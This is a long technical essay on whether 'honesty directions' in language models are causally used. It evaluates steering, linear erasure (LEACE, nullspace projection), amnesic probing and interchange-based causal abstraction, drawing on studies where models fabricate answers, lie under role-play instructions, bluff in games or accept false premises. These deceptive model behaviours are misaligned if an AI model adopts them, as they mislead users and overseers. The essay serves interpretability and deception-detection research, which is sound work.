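These pushes often produced strings of repeated words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers scored as wrong rose from 53% to 80% with a push towards dishonesty and to 78% with an equal push towards honesty. A direction that controlled honesty should have opposite effects when reversed, so damage to the text is a better explanation. The automatic scoring compared each answer with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, and that comparison means little when the answer is gibberish. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion and left pushes between zero and one activation length to be tested in later work.

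The direction may not have represented honesty. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. A probe could also distinguish almost perfectly between two copies of the model fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. The failure to steer is therefore weak evidence about honesty directions in general.

### Whether other directions do the same

Random directions of equal length are the standard control for the fourth premise. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used them on Llama-3.1-70B. It compared instructed deception, which the prompt asks for, with "spontaneous" deception, where the scenario only gives the model an incentive to deceive. Luikham fitted a difference-of-means direction for each kind and used both to suppress spontaneous fabrication (invented false answers).

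Subtracting the instructed-deception direction made the model honest in 96.55% of the scenarios where it had fabricated without steering. Subtracting the spontaneous-deception direction made it honest in 86.2% of them, and six random directions did so in an average of 35%. The number of scenarios was small, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the fitted directions have an effect that random ones don't.

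The 35% in the control also matters, because without it a reader might credit the fitted directions with the whole effect. Some of the changes in the control may come from disrupting the model in general. Others may have nothing to do with steering, because Luikham selected scenarios in which the first reply was a fabrication, and a second attempt might sometimes have been honest without it.

Beating random directions is still a fairly easy test. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, adding a random vector typically shifts any one feature that later layers use by only about 1% of the vector's length. A direction fitted to almost any real contrast, such as formal and informal text, could have a larger effect. A harder control uses directions for properties that resemble honesty. Marks and Tegmark used a control of this kind, a direction for likely text, and it had a substantial effect on truth labels.

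More than one direction also works. Luikham's best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At layer 35, just above the steered layers, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions from that token was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. If they were as far apart in the steered layers, two nearly perpendicular directions both suppressed the same behaviour. Similarly, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, for other behaviours, seven styles of training prompt gave directions that differed from one another but steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify one direction as the model's own, though several directions could each overlap with it or act on different parts of the same mechanism.

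### When reading and steering come apart

Several experiments found directions that were good for detecting dishonesty or for changing it, but not both. One might expect a direction to be good for both if it were the model's honesty variable.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) could detect lies but not control them. The lies came from role-play instructions and a bluffing game. Nyoma represented each activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference prompts, and probes trained on one family of models then detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.93. Within Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, although all the lies used the same prompt template.

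Nyoma then took the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B and added it while the model answered eight factual questions. None of the eight answers contained the right word, but they included implausible ones, such as "Harmony" for the planet Mercury and "Snowfall" for Mount Everest. When Nyoma required a specific plausible false answer, none of the eight attempts succeeded at any layer or strength. Adding the direction at lower strength made the model say it wasn't sure. Subtracting it while the model was lying didn't restore the true answer in any of eight attempts.

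This doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction. With only eight questions, a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail on all of them about 6% of the time. The AUROC of 0.93 was also measured for the probes that compared model families, not for the vector Nyoma added. In another experiment, adding a related direction to GPT-2 small raised the average number of correct answers under a lying prompt from 7.7 to 10 out of 20. A coherent lie also requires a particular false answer as well as an intention to deceive, so adding the direction alone might not produce one even if the model uses that direction.

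Luikham found the reverse case. Directions from the last token of the prompt were the best for steering, although a probe for spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.93 on the tokens of the reply. A direction can therefore strongly affect deception even when the model's activations at that point, without steering, barely predict whether it will deceive. This is a problem for the argument from steering, because a real honesty variable has to vary with honesty before anyone intervenes. However, Luikham added the directions at every token, including those of the reply, where they may align with information that the model does use.

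The layer matters as well as the token. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio detected best at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and steered best between layers 11 and 15. For sycophancy, they detected best at layer 19 but steered best between layers 6 and 10, and the gap was similar for high-stakes situations. Early layers might hold what leads to a behaviour, while later layers hold a clearer record of it. If so, finding different directions for reading and steering is no reason to call either an artifact, but evidence for one can't be used as evidence for the other.

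### One vector for four tasks

The argument also depends on a direction meaning the same thing at every strength. Hewitt challenges this with two counterexamples in common language models. These are counterexamples to Olah's claims that, in a linear representation, a feature's intensity is the length of its vector and features combine by addition.

In the first experiment, a single direction steers a model for four different tasks, depending on how much of it one adds. One of the tasks is to write replies with a negative tone, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. At each of the four strengths, the vector steers for one task alone. This couldn't happen if later layers responded in proportion to the push. Suppose the effect on task *i* were

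effectᵢ = α(gᵢ · v)

where gᵢ describes how strongly that task responds to each entry of the activation. Doubling α would double every effect and leave their ratios unchanged. A direction that steered mainly for the first task at one strength would do so at every strength.

In the second experiment, one vector steers for one task and a second vector for another, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task. With proportional effects, the sum's effect on the third task would be

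g₃ · (v₁ + v₂) = g₃ · v₁ + g₃ · v₂

If neither vector affects the third task by itself, both terms are zero and so is their sum. The later layers must therefore process these vectors in a highly non-linear way.

One objection is that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt used gradient descent to adjust them until they had the desired effects, whereas an honesty direction is usually computed from averages of real activations, without any search for a vector with four meanings. On this view, the counterexamples show what an optimizer can force a network to do but don't show what the network's own features are like.

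Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider the other vectors more natural. An average of activations is also an odd object, and it isn't clear that adding one produces a natural state. Vectors fitted by gradient descent often steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it and explain how the definition excludes these cases, but grants that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

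The reply is right that a vector's source doesn't settle whether an intervention is natural. A more promising definition would call an intervention natural if the value it gives the model is one the model reaches on ordinary inputs, and if that value varies with the property on those inputs. Many steering experiments with difference-of-means vectors would fail this definition, including those at high strengths. Whether Hewitt's vectors also fail it would have to be tested.

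The counterexamples show that success at one strength is poor evidence about what an honesty direction does at another, though they don't show that such directions have several unrelated meanings. Researchers therefore need a dose-response curve to interpret a direction as well as to choose a strength, and the curve should measure other behaviours alongside honesty. Casey and colleagues' curve is reassuring about deception, since four increasing strengths all moved it the same way. It is weaker evidence about the unsteered model, because three of the four strengths lie outside the normal range.

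### From steering to use

Even if all four premises were true of one direction, the conclusion wouldn't follow with certainty, because steering shows only what a change can do. Adding an honesty direction might trigger honest replies by a route the model seldom uses, just as a fire alarm will empty a cinema, though on most nights the audience leaves because the film has ended.

A realist can answer that later layers must have learned to respond to the direction for some reason, most likely because they use it. This argument is fair when one direction works in many settings. Herbster and colleagues used a direction fitted to 50 scenarios about admitting mistakes to change behaviour in games, under direct pressure to lie, and in models that others had fine-tuned to conceal something. It would be surprising if that direction had no connection with anything the model uses, but the connection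 could be partial. The direction may mix an honesty variable with unused information, or overlap with variables for disclosure or for the instruction, and any of these would let it change the replies.

Steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, and sometimes that this response makes a model more open and less deceptive. That may be enough for a developer who wants this behaviour and can accept the side effects. But steering doesn't show that differences along the direction explain why the unsteered model is honest on one occasion and dishonest on another. The best available evidence for that is the drop in deception from 86% to 67% when Casey and colleagues used an ordinary honest value. This result comes from one model in one game, with no comparison between this direction and others at the same strength.

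## What removing the direction shows

Removing the direction tests whether a model's honesty depends on it, whereas steering tests whether a push along it is enough to change that honesty. If the model's honesty does depend on the direction, deleting the model's value along it should change its replies. Zou and colleagues included removal in their standard of evidence but reported no result from it for honesty.

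Deleting an honesty variable removes any difference along the direction between the occasions when the model would have told the truth and those when it would have lied, so it shouldn't simply make the model honest. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies to one prompt and 80% of its replies to another. If that difference depends on the direction, the two rates should converge after the deletion, but they could converge on a high rate or a low one.

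A sceptic who finds no such change can argue that the model doesn't use the direction:

1. The intervention removed the information about honesty that the direction carries.
2. It did so at the layers and tokens where the model would have used that information.
3. The model had no other copy to fall back on.
4. Its replies were as honest or dishonest as before.
5. Therefore, its honesty doesn't depend on this information.

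Only the fourth premise is easy to check. If removing the direction changes the replies, a realist can argue that the model was using the information, but has to show that the removal didn't damage something else.

### Three kinds of removal

The simplest method deletes one direction by subtracting the activation's component along it. Whether this removes the gap between the honest and dishonest means depends on the direction. In the earlier example of two directions 83 degrees apart, the honest mean exceeded the dishonest mean by 2 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second. Deleting the difference-of-means direction removes this gap, but deleting the discriminant direction leaves a gap of (1.99, −0.05), and a new probe fitted to the resulting activations still has an AUROC of 0.76.

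*LEACE* (2023) proves that when this gap is zero, so that the classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. The proof covers every convex loss, including those of logistic regression and least squares. For such a loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If both classes have the same mean, the probe's output there is the same for both, so always giving that output would do at least as well. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat a constant output, the means are equal.

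A second method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and fits another probe to what is left. It repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. The method works with any kind of linear probe, but it may remove a large part of the activation.

The third method, which gives *LEACE* its name, equalizes the means in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, such as honest and dishonest, its formula reduces to

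h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the class means and *w* is the discriminant direction. The method reads the value along one direction and subtracts it along the other. In the example, with equally large classes, the average squared change to an activation is 1.8. Setting every activation's value along the difference of means to the overall average would also equalize the means, but with an average squared change of 5.0. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain deletion and LEACE coincide if the entries are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but real activations are rarely like this.

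Even perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If four honest replies score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four dishonest ones all score 0, both means are 0, but the honest reply scores higher in three-quarters of the pairs. Differences can also cancel between settings. Suppose honest replies score 1 higher than dishonest ones in sales chats and 1 lower in coding tasks. With equal numbers from each setting, the overall gap is zero and LEACE has nothing to erase, although a probe fitted to either setting could still tell honest replies from dishonest ones. Later layers aren't linear, so they may also be able to use information that no linear probe can find.

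### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a language model to test whether the model used it. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical information from the final layer of BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version below, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

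| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The phrase-end result shows that decoding information from a model doesn't establish that the model is still using it. A probe could find where phrases ended, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in earlier layers.

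The control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them nearly destroyed BERT's accuracy, but so did removing 738 random directions, because BERT's activations have only 768 entries. When the words were masked, both removals left the same accuracy, 4.7%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but by their own rule, a drop no larger than the control's isn't evidence that BERT uses them.

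In a second control, they restored the information by attaching a label for each word's part of speech to the altered activation and retraining the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the model had been missing the part of speech. This exceeded the original 94%, but attaching the labels and retraining also raised accuracy by three or four points when nothing had been removed. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that removal had also destroyed other information.

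### When the answer barely changes

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, removed truth directions from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. When told to play a European scholar living in 1500, the models called 41 to 89% of that period's common falsehoods true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Their truth probe readings shifted the same way. One might infer from the probe readings alone that the persona changes what the model represents as true, and that this representation produces the answer.

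Removal tests the second step. If the persona works by raising the value along the truth directions, deleting that value should return the answers to normal. Ghosh found that deleting it reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a persona had raised the share of falsehoods endorsed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that increase would lower the share only to about 57%. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

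This is fairly good evidence that the persona can change the answer by another route, because it can't act through a value that has been removed. Ghosh suspects another feature at the answer position but is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. The result is weaker evidence about honesty, since a model playing a scholar of 1500 isn't lying. The persona might also make a model agree with statements in general. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a comparison that would help here, between falsehoods that people of the period believed and falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't.

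Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, got an even clearer null result from Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They tested 25 facts, using five ways of putting a falsehood into the prompt for each. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, for example by asking how many people live in London, the capital of France, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for only one to four.

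It gave 29 wrong answers in total. In 25 of them, the right name was still among the top ten in the later layers, according to a readout that converts activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Davide and Collovà call these right names suppressed, and tried to restore them by deleting different directions in layers 19 to 29.

| Direction deleted | True answer restored | Outputs changed |
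|---|---|---|
| Probe for false premises | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| The false name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| The true name | 0 of 25 | 12 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 |

They trained the probe on 640 prompts about other facts, and conclude from its failure that information a probe can decode doesn't necessarily control the model's behavior. That is true in general, but this experiment is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% accurate in the layers where they deleted its direction, so they may have intervened too late.

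It is also doubtful that deleting the direction would make the model accept fewer falsehoods. A model that notices a false premise can correct it, so deleting the information that the premise is false should make the model accept more falsehoods. These 25 prompts could not show such an increase, because the model had already accepted the falsehood in each. A better test would delete the probe's direction on the 96 prompts where the model had resisted the falsehood, and check whether the model then accepted it.

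The success with the false name has a simpler explanation than a truth variable. Deleting the direction for a name makes it hard for the model to produce that name. Davide and Collovà confirmed this on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Deleting the true name's direction removed the name from 99 of the answers, including one where the model then attributed the *Divine Comedy* to an author "named Italian". The 11 restored answers show that the model could often give the right name once it was kept from giving the wrong one, though three other answers got worse.

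### Backups and incomplete removals

Removing information that a model uses can leave its behavior unchanged if the model has another copy of that information. Suppose two entries of an activation are each +1 when a reply will be honest and −1 when it won't, and later layers produce an honest reply if their sum is positive. Setting the first entry to 0 leaves a sum of +1 or −1, so no reply changes, even though the later layers use that entry. When the reply would have been dishonest, adding 3 to the first entry changes the sum from −2 to +1 and makes the reply honest. Steering along a direction can therefore work even when removing that direction has no effect.

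In this example, the difference of means would point along both entries, and deleting that direction would remove both copies. A backup that survives linear erasure must be somewhere else, such as at another token or in a form that linear probes can't read. Later layers may also recompute the information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy.

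Facts may be especially hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If one layer loses the information that Tokyo is in Japan, the model could recall it at the next. For this reason, *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases a property from every layer in turn.

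Other null results come from incomplete removals. After Jayabahu deleted a direction for the secret bit in the ally and rival game, a new probe could still read the bit perfectly, so the model may have been able to read it too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls a removal complete if a separate validation probe assigns equal probability to every possible value of the property when run on the altered activation. This test is stricter than checking the probe that supplied the direction, because that probe is certain to fail once its direction is removed.

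Two further tests would help to distinguish these explanations:

| Why nothing changed | A new probe at the same layer and token | Complete removal at every layer and token |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | fails | changes nothing |
| The removal was incomplete | succeeds | changes the replies |
| The researcher chose the wrong layer or token | fails | changes the replies |
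| The model had a backup elsewhere | fails | changes the replies |

If removing the honesty information from one layer doesn't change the model's replies, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may have a backup copy in another. The researcher could test this by removing the information from one layer at a time, then from several together. If removing it from some single layer changes the replies, the first choice was wrong, but if the replies change only when it is removed from several, there was probably a backup. All these tests would leave a non-linear copy intact, so even if the replies never change, that shows only that the model doesn't need the information in linear form.

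### Which parts of a truth direction matter

Tiwari and colleagues tested Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer incorrectly. As a probe, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting it switched 18.1% of the model's answers between True and False. Tiwari and colleagues then tried to find out which parts of the direction produced this effect.

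They then divided the activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. This autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which only a small fraction are active on any one token. If *w* is the probe's direction, its score is approximately

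w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + …

A feature can therefore point in almost the same direction as the probe but add nothing to the score if it is never active. For example, a feature with a dot product of 0.9 and a strength of 0 adds 0, while one with a dot product of 0.2 and a strength of 10 adds 2.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, ignoring their strength. They made a second ranking by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False was to a small change in each feature. The top 200 of each ranking had only 22 features in common, though chance would give two or three. They then removed different sets of 16 features:

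| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 shared features, the proportion of changed answers rose to 27%, compared with about 6% for features favoured only by the probe and 1% for random ones. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using the same statements they tested them on. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the proportions were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, respectively.

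The random features are also a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given token and removing 16 at random will often remove almost nothing. The features closest to the probe's direction are a better control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but changed half as many answers, so the size of the disturbance can't explain why removing the shared features changed more.

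Tiwari and colleagues conclude from the results that a probe's direction alone doesn't identify the features a model uses. The first row of the table is more favourable to the probe. Deleting the features that contributed most to its score changed almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction, so this probe was detecting something that affects the output. Judging features by their angle to the probe was misleading because it ignored how active they were.

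It is less clear whether that something is truth. In the experiment discussed earlier, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. This is partly because the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements, but its True answers were also more likely to change (about 12% did, compared with 4% of its False answers). Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, since 74 of the changed answers had been right and only 16 had been wrong. Removing the features therefore made the model follow the instruction to deceive more often, rather than restoring honesty.

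A realist could say that the features had kept the model answering truthfully despite its instructions. The same pattern could also arise if the features make "True" more likely whatever the statement, and the model's correct answers happened to be easier to change. Setting each feature to its average strength instead of zero could distinguish these explanations, because it keeps any constant effect and removes only the variation between statements. If that variation tracks truth, removing it should make "True" less likely for true statements and more likely for false ones. If only the constant effect matters, few answers should change.

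A small total effect can also hide larger effects that partly cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the last features removed had the opposite effect. Testing only the largest set would have underestimated the effect of removing most of the smaller ones.

### When removal does too much

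A change in behaviour after removal is evidence that the model uses the direction, but only if the removal left other properties alone. Fluent output doesn't establish this. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, every answer was still a valid True or False, but a model that has lost a fact can also give valid answers. For honesty, the obvious check is to ask the same factual questions in a neutral setting. If the model can no longer answer them, it has lost knowledge, and its replies under pressure will be less accurate whether or not the removal affected its honesty.

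As with steering, removing directions for other real properties is a stricter control than removing random ones. These control directions should account for about as much of the variation between activations as the honesty direction does, because removing a direction with little variation hardly affects the model.

Some damage is hard to avoid because honesty overlaps with other properties. If most honest replies in the data are also true, erasing honesty will erase some information about truth. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant of LEACE, called SPLINCE, that equalizes the class means while preserving the activations' covariance with a second label. With truth as the second label, a researcher could erase honesty and keep more of the information about truth. This works only if some replies in the data are honest but false, or dishonest but true.

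The instruction in the prompt creates the same problem. If the direction represents only which instruction the prompt contained, deleting it would remove that information and so bring the model's behaviour under the two instructions closer together, as deleting an honesty variable would. To rule this out, a researcher could delete the direction in scenarios that never mention honesty, some of which lead the model to lie by giving it something to gain. The deletion should still narrow the gap between the rates of lying with and without that incentive if the direction represents honesty, but not if it represents only the instruction.

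A researcher could adapt Elazar and colleagues' test, which gives the deleted information back to the model. After deleting the direction, the researcher would set the value along it to the honest average for responses that were originally honest, and to the dishonest average for the others. If the original pattern of honesty returned, the difference between those two values would be enough to account for what the model had lost. If it didn't, the deletion would have removed something more detailed than whether the response was honest.

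## What swapping values along the direction shows

Interchange replaces the model's value along the direction with one it reached on another input. This avoids a weakness of the steering experiments, where most of the effect came from values far above the normal range. Interchange is also a stricter test, because it succeeds only if the model gives the particular output that the hypothesis predicts for that pair of inputs. A steering experiment counts as a success if replies become more honest, and a removal experiment if they change in roughly the expected way.

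*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation at that location, and inserts it into a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally output 6. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the total, 15. Damage to the network is unlikely to produce exactly 12. Steering at the same location might show only that the output goes up, and removal only that the network starts making mistakes.

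### Causal abstraction

The researcher's hypothesis about addition is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Causal abstraction is a precise sense in which such a model can correctly describe a network. The network is the low-level model *L* and the hypothesis is the high-level model *H*. A map τ translates the network's states into values of the hypothesis's variables. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, *H* is an abstraction of *L* if

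τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

for every input *x* and every intervention that sets a part *I* of the network to a value *i*. In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change in the simple model.

Researchers can rarely test every swap. If the three numbers range from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of inputs to swap between, and a language model has far more possible inputs. Researchers therefore test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. If the output is yes or no and both are equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

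### Distributed alignment search

A variable may lie along a direction instead of in a single entry of the activation. Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden entries:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and the researcher swaps in the first input from a run where both are 1. The output should become "true". Swapping the entry h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Swapping the value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output is "true". The network does store its first input, but along a direction that involves both entries.

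Distributed alignment search finds such directions by fitting them to the results of swaps:

1. Write down a causal model of the task and choose the variable to look for.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions, *k*.
3. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and use the causal model to work out what each swap should make the network output.
4. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. Rotate both activations, replace the first *k* entries of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
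5. Run the later layers on the result and measure how far the output is from the predicted one.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce this error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat from step 4.
7. Test the finished rotation on new pairs.

With one dimension, step 4 is the same as the interchange formula for a direction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what the variable is and then searches for where the network represents it. The search returns a best rotation even if the network has no such variable, so the only evidence for the variable is how well the swaps work.

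Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "true", while A, B, C, C is "false". The natural hypothesis is that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Swapping the values of these two intermediate variables in the first layer produced the predicted output 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alignment with groups of single neurons. Accuracy was about 50% for a rival hypothesis, that the network stores only the identity of the first object.

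In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". They found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, again with an accuracy of 100%. But when they searched inside that subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The swap had changed the information about both words together, and later layers could then compute the relation. An apparent honesty variable might split in the same way, for example into a record of what the prompt asks for and a record of what the model has to gain. Testing this would require a second search inside the subspace.

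The search can also find directions that produce the predicted outputs in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed the matching task at chance. The search failed when the hidden layer was small, but it began to find such directions when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Language models have high-dimensional activations, so a high score on a trained model is more convincing if the same search fails on a randomized copy.

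### Telling honesty from belief and answer

Suppose a model believes that Tokyo is in Japan. In the base run, it is told to lie and answers "no" to "Is Tokyo in Japan?" In source run 1, it honestly answers "yes" to "Is Lima in Peru?", and in source run 2, it honestly answers "no" to "Is Lima in Chile?"

Let the belief *b* be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let honesty *q* be +1 if the model says what it believes and −1 if it says the opposite. The answer is then *a* = *bq*. In the base run *b* is +1 and *q* is −1, so *a* is −1. Each hypothesis about the direction predicts a different pair of results:

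| What the direction carries | Swap from source 1 (honest, believes "yes") | Swap from source 2 (honest, believes "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | "yes" | "yes" |
| Belief | "no" | "yes" |
| Answer | "yes" | "no" |
| Nothing the model uses | "no" | "no" |

If the direction carries honesty, both sources change *q* to +1, and the model answers according to its belief about Tokyo. If the direction carries belief, source 1 changes nothing because the belief was already "yes". Source 2 changes the belief to "no", and the model answers "yes" because it is still lying. If the direction carries the answer, the model gives the same answer the source run would have given.

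We need both sources because we can't distinguish honesty from the answer with source 1 alone, or from belief with source 2 alone. Together they give four possible pairs of outputs, one for each row of the table.

A direction can pass a steering test and fail a swap test. Suppose an activation has two entries, *b* and *q*, and the later layers output "yes" if their product is positive. The base activation is (1, −1). Adding 2 times the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (2.41, 0.41), and the model outputs "yes", which looks like honesty. But source 2 has the activation (−1, 1), and both activations have the value 0 along the mixed direction, so swapping that value changes nothing. The model still outputs "no", whereas swapping an honesty variable would change the output to "yes". Swapping along (0, 1) gives "yes" from both sources.

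The honesty pattern, "yes" from both sources, could also appear if the swap simply made "yes" more likely. The researcher can check this by repeating the test on a base run where the model believes "no" and lies by saying "yes". If the direction carries honesty, both sources should now produce "no". The direction might also carry the instruction, since the model was presumably told to be honest in both sources. The researcher can test for this with a third source, in which the model answers honestly although the prompt tells it to lie. Swapping in the value from this source should still turn the lie about Tokyo into "yes" if the direction carries honesty, but should leave the answer at "no" if it carries the instruction. Finally, a swap that produces the source's answer doesn't prove that the subspace holds an answer variable, because a subspace that carries belief and honesty together would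 give the same result.

Questions with many possible answers would make the test harder to pass by accident. Suppose the model lies that the capital of France is Lyon, and the swapped-in value comes from an honest reply that the capital of Peru is Lima. The model should then answer "Paris" if the swap changes honesty, but "Lima" if it changes the answer itself.

### Correctness in *The Confidence Manifold*

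In *The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues applied steering, alignment search and erasure to one property, whether an answer is correct. They inserted correct and incorrect answers, mainly from TruthfulQA, into the models' context and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

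In the steering experiment, researchers added a correctness direction while Qwen2-7B answered 617 questions that they hadn't used to find it. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest steering away from correctness and 52% with the strongest steering towards it. The difference between the two extremes was 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The error rates are rough because the researchers graded each reply by counting the words it shared with the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers.

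Erasing a single direction lowered the probe's AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models. Cho and colleagues call the erased subspace necessary, but their test shows only that it is necessary for the probe, because they didn't measure what the models said after the erasure. Iterative nullspace projection had a weaker effect, leaving the AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

Cho and colleagues used alignment search to find out how many dimensions carry the effect, trying numbers from 1 to 32. The table gives the AUROC for correctness at three of these settings.

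| Model | 1 dimension | Best number of dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. The table shows that in every model, using one dimension works almost as well as using the best number of dimensions, so the results are compatible with a single direction.

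However, "causal" is misleading here, because Cho and colleagues swapped values in stored activations and never passed the altered activations to the model's later layers. They counted a swap as successful if it changed the prediction of a classifier they had trained. The five-dimension limit therefore describes how many dimensions a classifier needs, and the model itself might depend on more dimensions or on different ones. Only the steering experiment changed the models' own answers. Emneby and colleagues, by contrast, measured the model's output when they swapped birth years, and even their best direction moved that output only part of the way.

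The study also tells us little about honesty, because a model that sincerely repeats one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA is honest but incorrect.

### Dormant pathways

A swap can produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues give an example with a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden activation is (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first entry has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Normally, only the third entry carries the signal to the output.

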